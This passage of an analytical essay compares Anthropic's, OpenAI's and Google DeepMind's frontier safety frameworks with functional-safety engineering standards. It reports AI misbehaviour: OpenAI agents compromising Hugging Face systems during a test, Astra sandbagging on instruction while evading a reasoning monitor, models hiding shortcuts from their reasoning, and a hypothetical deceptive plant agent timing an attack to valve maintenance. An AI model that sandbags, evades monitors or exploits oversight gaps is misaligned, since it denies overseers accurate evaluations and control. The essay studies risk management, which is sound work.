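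The closest engineering idea is GAMAB, the railway principle that compares a new system with existing ones. However, a new train usually replaces an old one, and society has already accepted the risk of the old trains. A new AI model may add to the models already available, and perhaps nobody has accepted their risk. The argument also works better for misuse than for misalignment. A terrorist can switch to another company's model, but sabotage by a competitor's model does not make sabotage by Anthropic's any less likely.

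Anthropic limits how it can use this argument. It must acknowledge in its Risk Report when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model's marginal contribution is small. If the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk, it must compare its safeguards with those of competitors, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. These requirements are useful checks on honesty, and Mowshowitz welcomed the August report's coverage of both absolute and marginal risk. The requirements don't set a level of absolute risk at which Anthropic would have to stop.

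### The collective-action argument and its critics

Anthropic says it made the change because of a collective-action problem, in which the danger to the world depends on what every frontier developer does. If a careful company paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier and to influence the others. An unconditional promise to pause could then make the world less safe. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

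Much depends on how competitors respond. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls the company's strategy a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best for the leading company, but acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the field.

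Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company that races to the frontier to set an example encourages others to race too. He considers this a bad bargain if the example isn't good enough, and calls Anthropic's safety practices "woefully inadequate". He also notes that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place. He disagrees more deeply with Amodei about whether careful operation and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable at all. He agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social effects, but doesn't think Amodei has argued for the same conclusion about superintelligence.

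Competitors that copy Anthropic's good practices may also copy its weaker promises. So may legislators, who have already built on the companies' frameworks, according to GovAI. The original promise to pause was one of the clearest commitments they could have copied.

The collective-action argument also supports a smaller change than the one Anthropic made. The company could have kept its promise to pause and added an exception for when it had strong evidence of a reckless competitor. Instead, it promises to delay only when it has strong evidence that its competitors are far behind or careful. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell. In those cases, the old policy required it to stop until its safeguards were ready, while the new one allows it to continue.

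### Crossing the automated-research threshold

By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic was close to the threshold for automated research. Its public August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated that the figures in the private version of Anthropic's report implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed in July. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation, concluded in November that it had been.

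Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress to within 2%, so these people may have disagreed about little except which side of the line to choose. The missing evidence is a bigger problem for readers outside the two organisations. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers to move faster. This worry is legitimate for a company concerned about a race, but the redactions leave the public to rely on METR's judgement.

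Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Help Net Security reported that month, in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, that Anthropic rated the risk of the model behaving unsafely in high-stakes settings as low. According to Zinner, the system card (Anthropic's document describing a model's tests and risks) states that Mythos 5.2 had not met the automated-research threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

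The next day, Anthropic said in an amendment to its investor prospectus that it had determined the threshold was met. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes. Acting on a forecast is sensible here, since an acceleration appears in benchmark results only after the research behind it is done. Anthropic had acknowledged in an earlier amendment that it once noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. But Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page.

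Under the old mechanism, crossing a threshold required Anthropic to have the matching safeguards or stop. Under version 3.4, crossing a threshold requires the measures in Anthropic's own column of the table, such as logging all critical AI development. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is in the lead probably does not apply, because that promise requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

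### The training delay of November 2026

On 30 November, however, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the announcement as a sequel to Amodei's September call for a slowdown. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

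Amodei said that Anthropic delayed training because it had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" (quoted on the forum LessWrong in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic wanted to protect the new model's weights better and improve its alignment, and Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. He did not mention a capability threshold in his explanation, but the delay came less than three weeks after Anthropic had declared the automated-research threshold met, so the two may well have been related. Version 3.4 of the policy did not require the delay, and Anthropic presented it as voluntary. The policy does say that the company would strongly consider pausing in cases its commitments do not cover.

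In substance, this is what the original policy promised, since Anthropic judged its safeguards too weak for the next model and waited. But outsiders don't know what standard the safeguards must meet. Under the old policy, they could have compared the safeguards with a published description of the required ASL. Now, if pretraining begins in January, they won't be able to tell whether Anthropic reached the level of security it wanted or decided to stop waiting.

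Archimedes, a commenter on the LessWrong post, asked whether the company might just have finished a round of pretraining and be using its computers for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that faking a pause after such a public statement would be risky because somebody would probably blow the whistle. Both points are fair. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and a company that only wanted good publicity could have chosen a smaller sacrifice. He still rejects a general halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, although he writes that if Anthropic came to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop".

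The next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027, six months after the last one. If that report covers a model that Anthropic considers past the automated-research threshold, and the public version is heavily redacted, the policy will require a full outside review for the first time. Anthropic could avoid that requirement by concluding, as it did for Mythos 5.2, that only its future models will meet the threshold.

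## OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks: capability levels that trigger safeguards

Anthropic has largely replaced fixed levels with arguments about risk, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind still build their frameworks around capability levels. When a model reaches a level, the company has to put certain safeguards in place before releasing it, and sometimes before developing it further.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still appears to be in its second version, from April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced plans to "evolve" the framework, but in September the company still judged its Astra model by the version 2 thresholds.

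### Severe harm and the capabilities OpenAI tracks

OpenAI's framework covers severe harm. A harm counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A cyberattack that shut down a group of hospitals and killed 50 patients would fall far below this level, so OpenAI would have to address it through its other safety measures. Unlike Anthropic's definition of "catastrophic risk", OpenAI's definition includes numbers, but only for how bad the harm is, not for how probable it is.

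OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a way for the capability to lead to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** Tests can closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** The harm would reach the level in the definition.
- **Net new:** People could not cause the same harm, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
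- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** People would feel the harm immediately, or nobody would have a feasible way to prevent it.

Three categories currently qualify, each with a High and a Critical threshold. In the cybersecurity row, a zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and a hardened system is one with extra defences against attack.

| Category | High | Critical |
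|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help to create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Without human intervention, finds zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, critical real-world systems and develops working exploits for them; or devises and carries out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal |
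| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Does AI research at a superhuman level, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

In OpenAI's framework, High capability significantly increases an existing kind of risk, while Critical capability creates a new kind with no ready precedent. The first version of the framework included persuasion as a category, but OpenAI decided that the risks of persuasion do not fit the criteria.

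OpenAI lists only risks it can measure, which excludes some of the least understood dangers. It puts these in separate research categories, which include a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards and to underperform deliberately on tests. These categories have no High or Critical thresholds of their own, but they can affect the safeguards for a model that is High or Critical in a listed category.

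### What each level requires

OpenAI must protect the weights of a model with High capability during development and have adequate safeguards against misuse before releasing it. If the model has High capability in cybersecurity, OpenAI also needs safeguards against misalignment before using it on a large scale internally. High capability in AI self-improvement is an exception and requires only security controls.

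A Critical model needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI never plans to release it. A model that can break into hardened systems might escape the computers OpenAI trains it on. Version 2 sets no standard for these safeguards and requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified one.

OpenAI starts with automated tests and chooses in advance the scores that would indicate a model has reached a capability threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, considers the scores along with other evidence and can ask for a deeper investigation. It then recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it.

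### What "sufficiently minimize" leaves open

The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. To show that they do, staff list the ways the harm could happen, match safeguards to each, and choose a measure and a target for how well each safeguard works. This is similar to how an engineer traces a hazard to a safety function. The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the remaining risk is low enough.

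OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) advertised stronger requirements for what it means in practice to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, objects that the sections on safeguards don't specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This is a serious gap, because two members of the group could both say that a risk was sufficiently minimized while accepting very different levels of it. Suppose one would accept a yearly chance of one in 100 that a model causes 5,000 deaths, and the other only one in 100,000. The expected toll is 50 deaths a year under the first standard and one death every 20 years under the second.

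Test results don't settle the question either. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its 8.5% failure rate would fall within the band for SIL 1 if it were a failure rate on demand. However, unlike a dangerous pressure rise in a reactor, an attacker can reword a refused request and try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would succeed at least once 83% of the time. The comparison is also unfair to OpenAI, because it designed the tests to be unusually hard and has other safeguards behind the model's refusals. A useful target would have to cover the refusals and other safeguards together, against an attacker who keeps trying.

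The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the change, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

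This is a form of the marginal-risk argument that Anthropic also uses. The conditions stop OpenAI from matching its least careful competitor but allow it to come close. If a competitor blocked 10% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could meet the condition about being more protective by blocking 20%. Any stricter limit would then have to come mainly from the condition about overall risk, which OpenAI assesses itself.

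### Astra in August 2026

OpenAI was already slowing some of its training when it began to worry about Astra. Other OpenAI agents had compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Astra wasn't involved, but OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it secured its research computers.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability. Internal tests over the previous few days had shown significant advances in cybersecurity and agentic coding, and experts had also assessed the model. OpenAI published no scores at that stage.

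The framework has no explicit rule for a capability that OpenAI cannot rule out. It requires extra safeguards during development if a model has reached the Critical level or if OpenAI forecasts that it will. Staff are also supposed to start preparing safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision. OpenAI treated its doubt about Astra as sufficient reason to act. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required.

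OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules. It isolated test environments, restricted access to networks, encrypted the weights more strongly and extended its monitoring to all uses of Astra with tools. If the monitors flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

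By 18 August, many tasks had not yet moved to the new environments, and OpenAI was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It restarted a large run on 28 August, after the new requirements were in place. The Hugging Face incident and the doubts about Astra contributed to these delays, so they can't be attributed to the threshold alone.

Under a stricter reading of the framework, OpenAI would have had to stop all of Astra's development, because the rule for Critical models is to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet judged Astra to be Critical, and that it needed to keep working under stricter controls to test the model and the safeguards. This is reasonable, but outsiders can't check when OpenAI would have met the condition for ending a halt. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before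 any model became this capable, and version 2 still contains no Critical standard to compare the safeguards with.

### From doubt to release

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can create working attacks from known flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. The score is less impressive than it looks because Astra may have seen some of the flaws during training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better than its predecessor on this test, and found and used two zero-days while taking it.

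The strongest evidence came from attacks on widely used software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that experts supervised Astra for safety but were not allowed to give it ideas. Astra broke out of a browser's protections after 29 hours, though that copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's defences. Adapting the attack to the public version took another 12 hours. Within 12 hours, Astra also found a way to gain greater control of a hardened operating system.

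Irregular, an outside security laboratory, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges in real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems and flaws of "all severity levels", so OpenAI could have argued that Astra fell slightly short, but to its credit it chose the stricter classification. That choice may have had few drawbacks for OpenAI by then, because it announced on the same day that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk for release.

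OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after it announced its doubts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the main protections, including training against jailbreaks and monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever customers use the model with tools. The company kept the most advanced cyber functions for approved users, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to create a trial exploit under its normal settings and 92% with the access OpenAI gives approved defenders. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

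Astra kept its Critical rating after OpenAI added these safeguards because the rating describes what the model can do. OpenAI bases its release decision on what it expects people, and Astra itself, to do with that ability once the safeguards are in place.

### Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google, 2026, version 3.1) defines Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody takes measures to reduce that risk. Google works out the main ways a model could cause such harm, then identifies the minimum abilities it would need.

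Google DeepMind's framework sets critical capability levels (CCLs) for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks, for harmful manipulation and for AI research. OpenAI's framework has no level for manipulation. A model reaches Google's manipulation level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Google calls this level exploratory.

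The cyber CCL is also quite different from OpenAI's thresholds. A model reaches it if it helps attackers with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm combines probability and severity, so it is close to what engineers call risk. OpenAI's thresholds describe feats that testers can try to reproduce. Google's threshold is closer to the harm that matters, but it is harder to test because testers also have to estimate how many attackers would use the help and how much damage they would do. In its report on an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, Google described its harm estimates for weapons scenarios as highly uncertain.

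To avoid discovering too late that a model has reached a CCL, Google sets a lower alert threshold. When a model reaches this threshold, staff assess how close it is to the CCL and plan a response. The response usually involves safeguards, but if staff decide that the model is still far from the CCL and its risks are acceptable, they may raise the threshold. This makes sense when a test turns out to be too easy, but a company under pressure to release a model can also raise the threshold, so its reasons for doing so are very important.

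### When Google calls a risk acceptable

In September 2025, version 3.0 added "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). Under the current version, Google deems a model's risk acceptable if it has reached none of the levels, because it should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to the harm. If a model has reached a misuse CCL, Google must judge that safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level before releasing it publicly. A safety case must support that judgement. Google must also protect the model's weights adequately.

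Among other things, staff consider how well the safeguards work, how many people will have access, how often people have attempted similar misuse, and what other public models can do. Google doesn't give a number for acceptable risk, whereas an engineer working under a functional safety standard would have to set a tolerable level first. Google says its assessments will often be partly subjective, and it wants safeguards to be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation".

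Google's framework restricts development less than OpenAI's and has no equivalent of OpenAI's rule to halt development at the Critical level. When a model reaches the cyber CCL, Google only has to protect the weights adequately; it does not need safeguards against misuse before it continues training or uses the model internally. For the CCLs on AI research, the safeguards must also be sufficient before high-risk internal use, but not before further development.

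In April 2026, version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which are lower levels for risks that are significant but not severe. One covers weapons that could cause harm on that scale. The other covers stealth and situational awareness. It applies when a model's ability to identify its surroundings and evade basic oversight is strong enough that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" without further safeguards. A model at a TCL needs an assessment of the remaining risk, but not a full safety case.

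*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, considers the TCLs an improvement but notes that the framework still relies on internal judgement. Without these new levels, a model could become much more useful to a poisoner or much better at avoiding oversight and still trigger nothing in the framework until it was almost capable of contributing to a severe catastrophe.

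### The levels applied to Gemini 4 Argon

Google gave its Gemini 4 Argon model to cybersecurity defenders first, according to *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (Riley, 2026). This fits the idea in the framework that a small, restricted release may carry much less risk than a public one.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against CCLs for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, and against TCLs for weapons and loss of control. For weapons, it also examines whether Argon recognised the tests or deliberately underperformed on them. For each kind of misuse, the report presents possible threats, tests of the model's abilities, independent testing and a conclusion, in that order. The later tests of safeguards cover cyberattacks and weapons but not manipulation, which suggests that Google judged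 the manipulation risk acceptable without needing special safeguards.

Two of Google's CCLs concern AI research. The lower one applies when AI has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates. The higher one applies when a model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost. Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, and found that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved. These findings imply that Argon was below both CCLs.

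Google's report also contains a broader assessment of the risk of losing control of the model, including a section on the assessment's key assumptions. A separate assessment covers whether Argon cheats or exceeds its instructions.

An assessment of cheating can mislead if it relies on a model's written reasoning. If a developer penalised a model for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning, the model might learn to take them without mentioning them, and anyone who read only the reasoning would think the model had improved.

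### Acting on what a developer cannot rule out

A developer that says it cannot rule out a capability is treating the model as dangerous until there is good evidence that it isn't, rather than reporting a measured risk. This can be sensible even when the danger is unlikely. If failing to prepare would do 100 times as much damage as an unnecessary delay, the delay is worthwhile once the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1%. Waiting until the danger is more likely than not would usually mean acting far too late.

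Capability tests are also much better at confirming a capability than at ruling one out. If Astra breaks into a browser, that shows it can, but if it fails, someone else might get it to succeed with better tools or more time. OpenAI therefore treats its test results as a lower bound. As a precaution, it treated Astra as High in biology after the model passed three of four indicative scores, although laboratory studies might later change that conclusion.

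Deliberate underperformance makes it even harder to rule out that a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect such behaviour if Astra attempted it covertly. Astra showed no sign in these tests of underperforming without instructions, but the result weakens any conclusion that a model is below a threshold because it scored badly.

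OpenAI's Critical threshold describes what a model can do, and the company chose to act while it was still unsure whether Astra had that ability. Google instead included this kind of uncertainty in the definition of its stealth TCL, so staff don't need to show that a model would undermine human control before the level applies. Google's alert thresholds serve a similar purpose for the CCLs.

Google's approach is more predictable because its written rule includes the precaution, but OpenAI's had stronger consequences in August. Under Google's framework, similar doubts about a model's cyber abilities would lead to a closer assessment and a response plan, and Google could continue training in the meantime. Neither company specifies how much doubt is enough to trigger a response. Few possibilities can be ruled out completely, so someone has to decide which ones are serious.

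Both companies also apply the precaution mainly to capabilities. For safeguards, they need only judge that the remaining risk of severe harm is sufficiently small or acceptable, without having to rule it out. No developer could release a useful model if it had to rule out every possible catastrophe. But under this standard, strong doubt about a model's abilities can delay a release by a few weeks, while the final decision depends on how much doubt about the safeguards the company will accept.

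## The same systems judged by both families

An engineer following functional safety standards would reject a driverless warehouse truck but have almost no way to assess a chat model that knows a lot of biology. A frontier developer would restrict the chat model and ignore the truck. An AI agent that runs a chemical plant needs both kinds of assessment, and they can give opposite results.

### A truck that misses one person in a hundred

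Suppose the truck carries pallets and stops when a small image classifier recognises a person in its path. The classifier misses one person in 100.

In TR 5469's terms, the truck is the equipment under control and stopping is the safety function. The classifier decides automatically when to stop, which puts it at usage level A1. It probably belongs in Class II, like the pedestrian detector in TR 5469's annex, which would give engineers a possible route to showing that it is safe enough.

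This classifier would fall far short of what that route requires. Suppose someone is in the truck's path five times a day, 250 days a year, and one time in 20 that person can't get out of the way. About 62 times a year, only the classifier can prevent a serious injury. At a 1% miss rate, the truck would seriously injure someone about every 19 months. If the company tolerates one such injury per truck every 1,000 years, the classifier may miss only about one person in 62,500, so its miss rate would have to be 625 times lower.

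*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025), a paper on military AI, lists 90% to 99% safety beside SIL 1. Those figures apply only to functions that act at most once a year. This classifier acts 1,250 times a year, so its 99% detection rate doesn't qualify, though a manager could easily think it does. A 1% miss rate might be fine if a laser scanner stopped the truck for any obstacle and the classifier only slowed it down early.

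The classifier is far from every capability threshold because it can't help anyone make a weapon, break into a computer or do AI research. Under Google's framework, a model that has reached none of the thresholds poses an acceptable risk. Google wrote that rule for frontier models and severe harm, so the truck is out of scope, although a literal reading would approve a truck that injures someone every 19 months.

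The size of the harm only partly explains why. With 10,000 of these trucks in use, there would be about 6,250 serious injuries a year, which arguably reaches the "thousands of people" in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. OpenAI still wouldn't track the risk, because it has to be "net new" compared with about 2021, and warehouse vehicles were hitting people long before then.

### A chat model that could guide a novice

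Suppose tests show that a chat model could guide someone with an ordinary science degree through making and using a known biological weapon. The model would cross Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, and Anthropic would have to keep its filters and other protections in place. OpenAI would rate the model High and need safeguards before release, and Google would need a safety case. None of the three companies would be looking for a fault, because the model is dangerous when it answers correctly.

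An engineer using TR 5469 could start the same analysis. An epidemic is a harm because it injures people's health, and the release of a pathogen is a hazardous event. The engineer would then struggle to specify a safety function, which has to keep the "equipment under control" in a safe state. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition defines this equipment as machinery, apparatus or plant used for activities such as manufacturing, transport or medicine. The closest match is the server that runs the model, but switching it off does not delete instructions that somebody has already copied.

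Risk assessment under TR 5469 covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, and developers have warned about this misuse for years, which is one argument for including the chat model anyway. But TR 5469 also excludes the control of malevolent action arising from a security threat, so an engineer who listed the misuse would find no method for dealing with it.

The other argument is that safety engineering has never required a fault for something to count as a safety problem. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, points out that a system can harm people while meeting its specification. For example, a car's specification might require it to get into the correct lane for a turn, and a separate safety requirement has to stop it from forcing other drivers to brake hard. By this reasoning, the chat model is an ordinary safety problem, and the obstacle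 is that functional safety standards cover only part of safety engineering.

If the same model helps someone poison a single neighbour, there is still no equipment under control, and one death is far below the scale of harm that Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks address. Developers have usage policies for such cases, but neither family covers them well. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) raise a similar problem about a model with a badly specified goal. They ask whether this becomes a hazardous event only when it could cause billions of dollars in damage, and who decides.

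### A frontier model that operates a plant

Researchers have connected language models to industrial equipment. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes an air-handling plant where an AI agent can change settings only through a fixed piece of software. The software checks whether the agent is allowed to change that setting, whether the new value is within range, and whether a person has recently changed anything. It also limits how far and how fast the agent can move a setting.

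*From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026) describes an assistant that writes control programs for a machine that sorts coloured metal discs. An engineer has to confirm each program before it goes onto the controller. The developers had to explain the machine's layout to the model because the list of signals didn't contain it. An agent that misunderstands a plant could make a dangerous mistake without any bad intent.

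Suppose a frontier model controls the flow of chemicals into the reactor from the discussion of TR 5469, and a conventional relief valve protects the reactor. The model is at usage level C, as in that discussion, because it affects how often the valve has to open. It is probably also Class III, and TR 5469 offers no adequate method for that combination.

Engineers could try to limit the agent so tightly that safety no longer depends on its quality. If even the worst permitted commands could raise the pressure dangerously only once a year, a valve that fails on at most 0.05% of demands would be good enough, as calculated earlier. The engineers could then argue that the agent belongs at level D, which requires "sufficient segregation and behaviour control", but an assessor might object that the agent still affects how often the valve has to work.

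The frontier developer would want to know whether the model could break out of the plant's network and whether it would deceive the operators. Anthropic's threshold on misaligned systems concerns global catastrophes, so a burst at one reactor is too small to meet it. But Anthropic thinks the threshold may later apply in "government and other high-stakes settings". A model that ran much of a country's power grid might well qualify.

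An honest but error-prone agent could therefore pass the developer's assessment and fail the plant's, while a deceptive agent could fail the developer's but pass the plant's if good limits restrict what it can do.

Deception also invalidates the engineers' calculation, which multiplies the rate of dangerous pressure rises by the probability that the valve fails and so assumes the two are unrelated. A valve that is out of service 0.05% of the time is unavailable for about four hours a year, and a random pressure rise will rarely fall within those hours. But an agent trying to cause damage that could read the maintenance schedule would raise the pressure during those hours, and the reactor could burst in the first year. Blocking the agent's commands during maintenance would solve this, but a calculation based on random failures gives the engineers no reason to consider it.

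*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a related case in which RobotCorp, a fictional company, wants to use Google's Gemini 2.5 to write software for the robots it makes, which share a workspace with people. RobotCorp's engineers try to reuse Google DeepMind's published argument that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming (secretly working against the people in charge of it).

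Google's argument did not transfer to RobotCorp's use of the model. It relied on Google's oversight, which customers don't get when they buy the model. It also covered only severe harm, which reviewers took to mean more than $1 billion. RobotCorp wanted losses below $10 million and a very low risk of injury to workers. A $500 million accident would be consistent with Google's claim but 50 times RobotCorp's limit.

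The team narrowed the use to product development, added checks on the code, and changed the robots to limit the damage if harmful code got through. Serious objections remained, including that the AI might act faster than its overseers could respond. RobotCorp finally changed its decision from deploying the agent to paying for more controls and evidence. The exercise was role-played without real test data, so it can't show how risky the agent would have been, but the mismatch between the two limits would also affect a real customer.

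### Six differences

| | Engineering standards | Frontier frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Harms that count | Any injury, and in IEC 61508 and UL 4600 also damage to property or the environment | Catastrophes; for OpenAI, thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| What is judged | A function or product in a stated use, as in TR 5469's usage levels | Mainly a model with open-ended uses, through capability thresholds |
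| Source of danger | Mostly too little ability, as with functional insufficiencies | Mostly too much ability, plus safeguards that fail |
| Intent | Foreseeable misuse counts, but TR 5469 excludes control of malevolent action | Malicious users and misaligned models are central |
| Baseline | A tolerable level based on the state of the art, or existing systems under GAMAB | Risk after safeguards, sometimes compared with other models |
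| Who decides | Developers, with customers, assessors or regulators who may refuse | The developer's leadership, with some outside review |

According to Khlaaf and Myers West, Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis for nuclear power, distinguished two scales of risk. Individual risk is the yearly probability that one person dies, and societal risk is the probability of an event that kills many. The standards mostly cover individual risk, while the frontier frameworks mostly cover societal risk. Starr thought democratic governments use a mixture of both, which is a good reason to keep both families.

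Giving the plant agent a more capable model can both reduce and increase the danger. The model will misread the reactor less often, but it may also be better at finding a way around its limits.

Even people who study the boundary between safety and security draw it in different places. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as protection from unintentional harm and security as protection from intentional harm, so the chat model's help with a weapon is a security problem. Khlaaf defines safety as preventing a system from harming the world, and security as preventing the world from harming the system. By that definition, the same help is a safety problem, because the model contributes to harm outside itself.

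The developers use different baselines. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses a 2023 baseline, OpenAI's criteria use one from about 2021, and Google's cyber level uses a world without generative AI. All three are fixed, so a company can't excuse a model by pointing to a competitor's recent release. But the companies also allow comparisons with competitors when they decide on safeguards or assess remaining risk.

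*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) warns that a shifting baseline can let the total risk rise unnoticed. If every new model raised the chance of a catastrophe by 20%, and developers accepted each increase as small, the chance would be about six times as high after ten models. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) makes the same criticism of comparisons with earlier AI. The state of the art also advances in engineering, but better technology there usually lowers the tolerable level of risk.

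Khlaaf and Myers West object most strongly to the difference in who decides how much risk is acceptable. In their account of Starr, experts in a democracy should measure the risk and let society decide how much to accept. They argue that AI companies have taken over that decision. They overstate a real contrast, because UL 4600 also lets a developer choose the acceptable risk, and a carmaker can ignore ISO/PAS 8800.

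Legislation is also reducing the difference between the two families. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 increasingly require developers to have frameworks, although companies' thresholds still differ. Anthropic suggests that standards organisations and auditors could review developers' arguments until governments take over that review.

### What the families share

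Both families allow for some remaining risk, which somebody has to judge. The relief valve will occasionally fail, and a misuse filter will occasionally miss a request. Both families also rely on layers of protection. The reactor has limits on the agent's commands and then the valve, while the chat model has its own refusals, then filters, then monitoring. Developers in both families also track safety after release, for example through UL 4600's safety performance indicators and Anthropic's regular Risk Reports.

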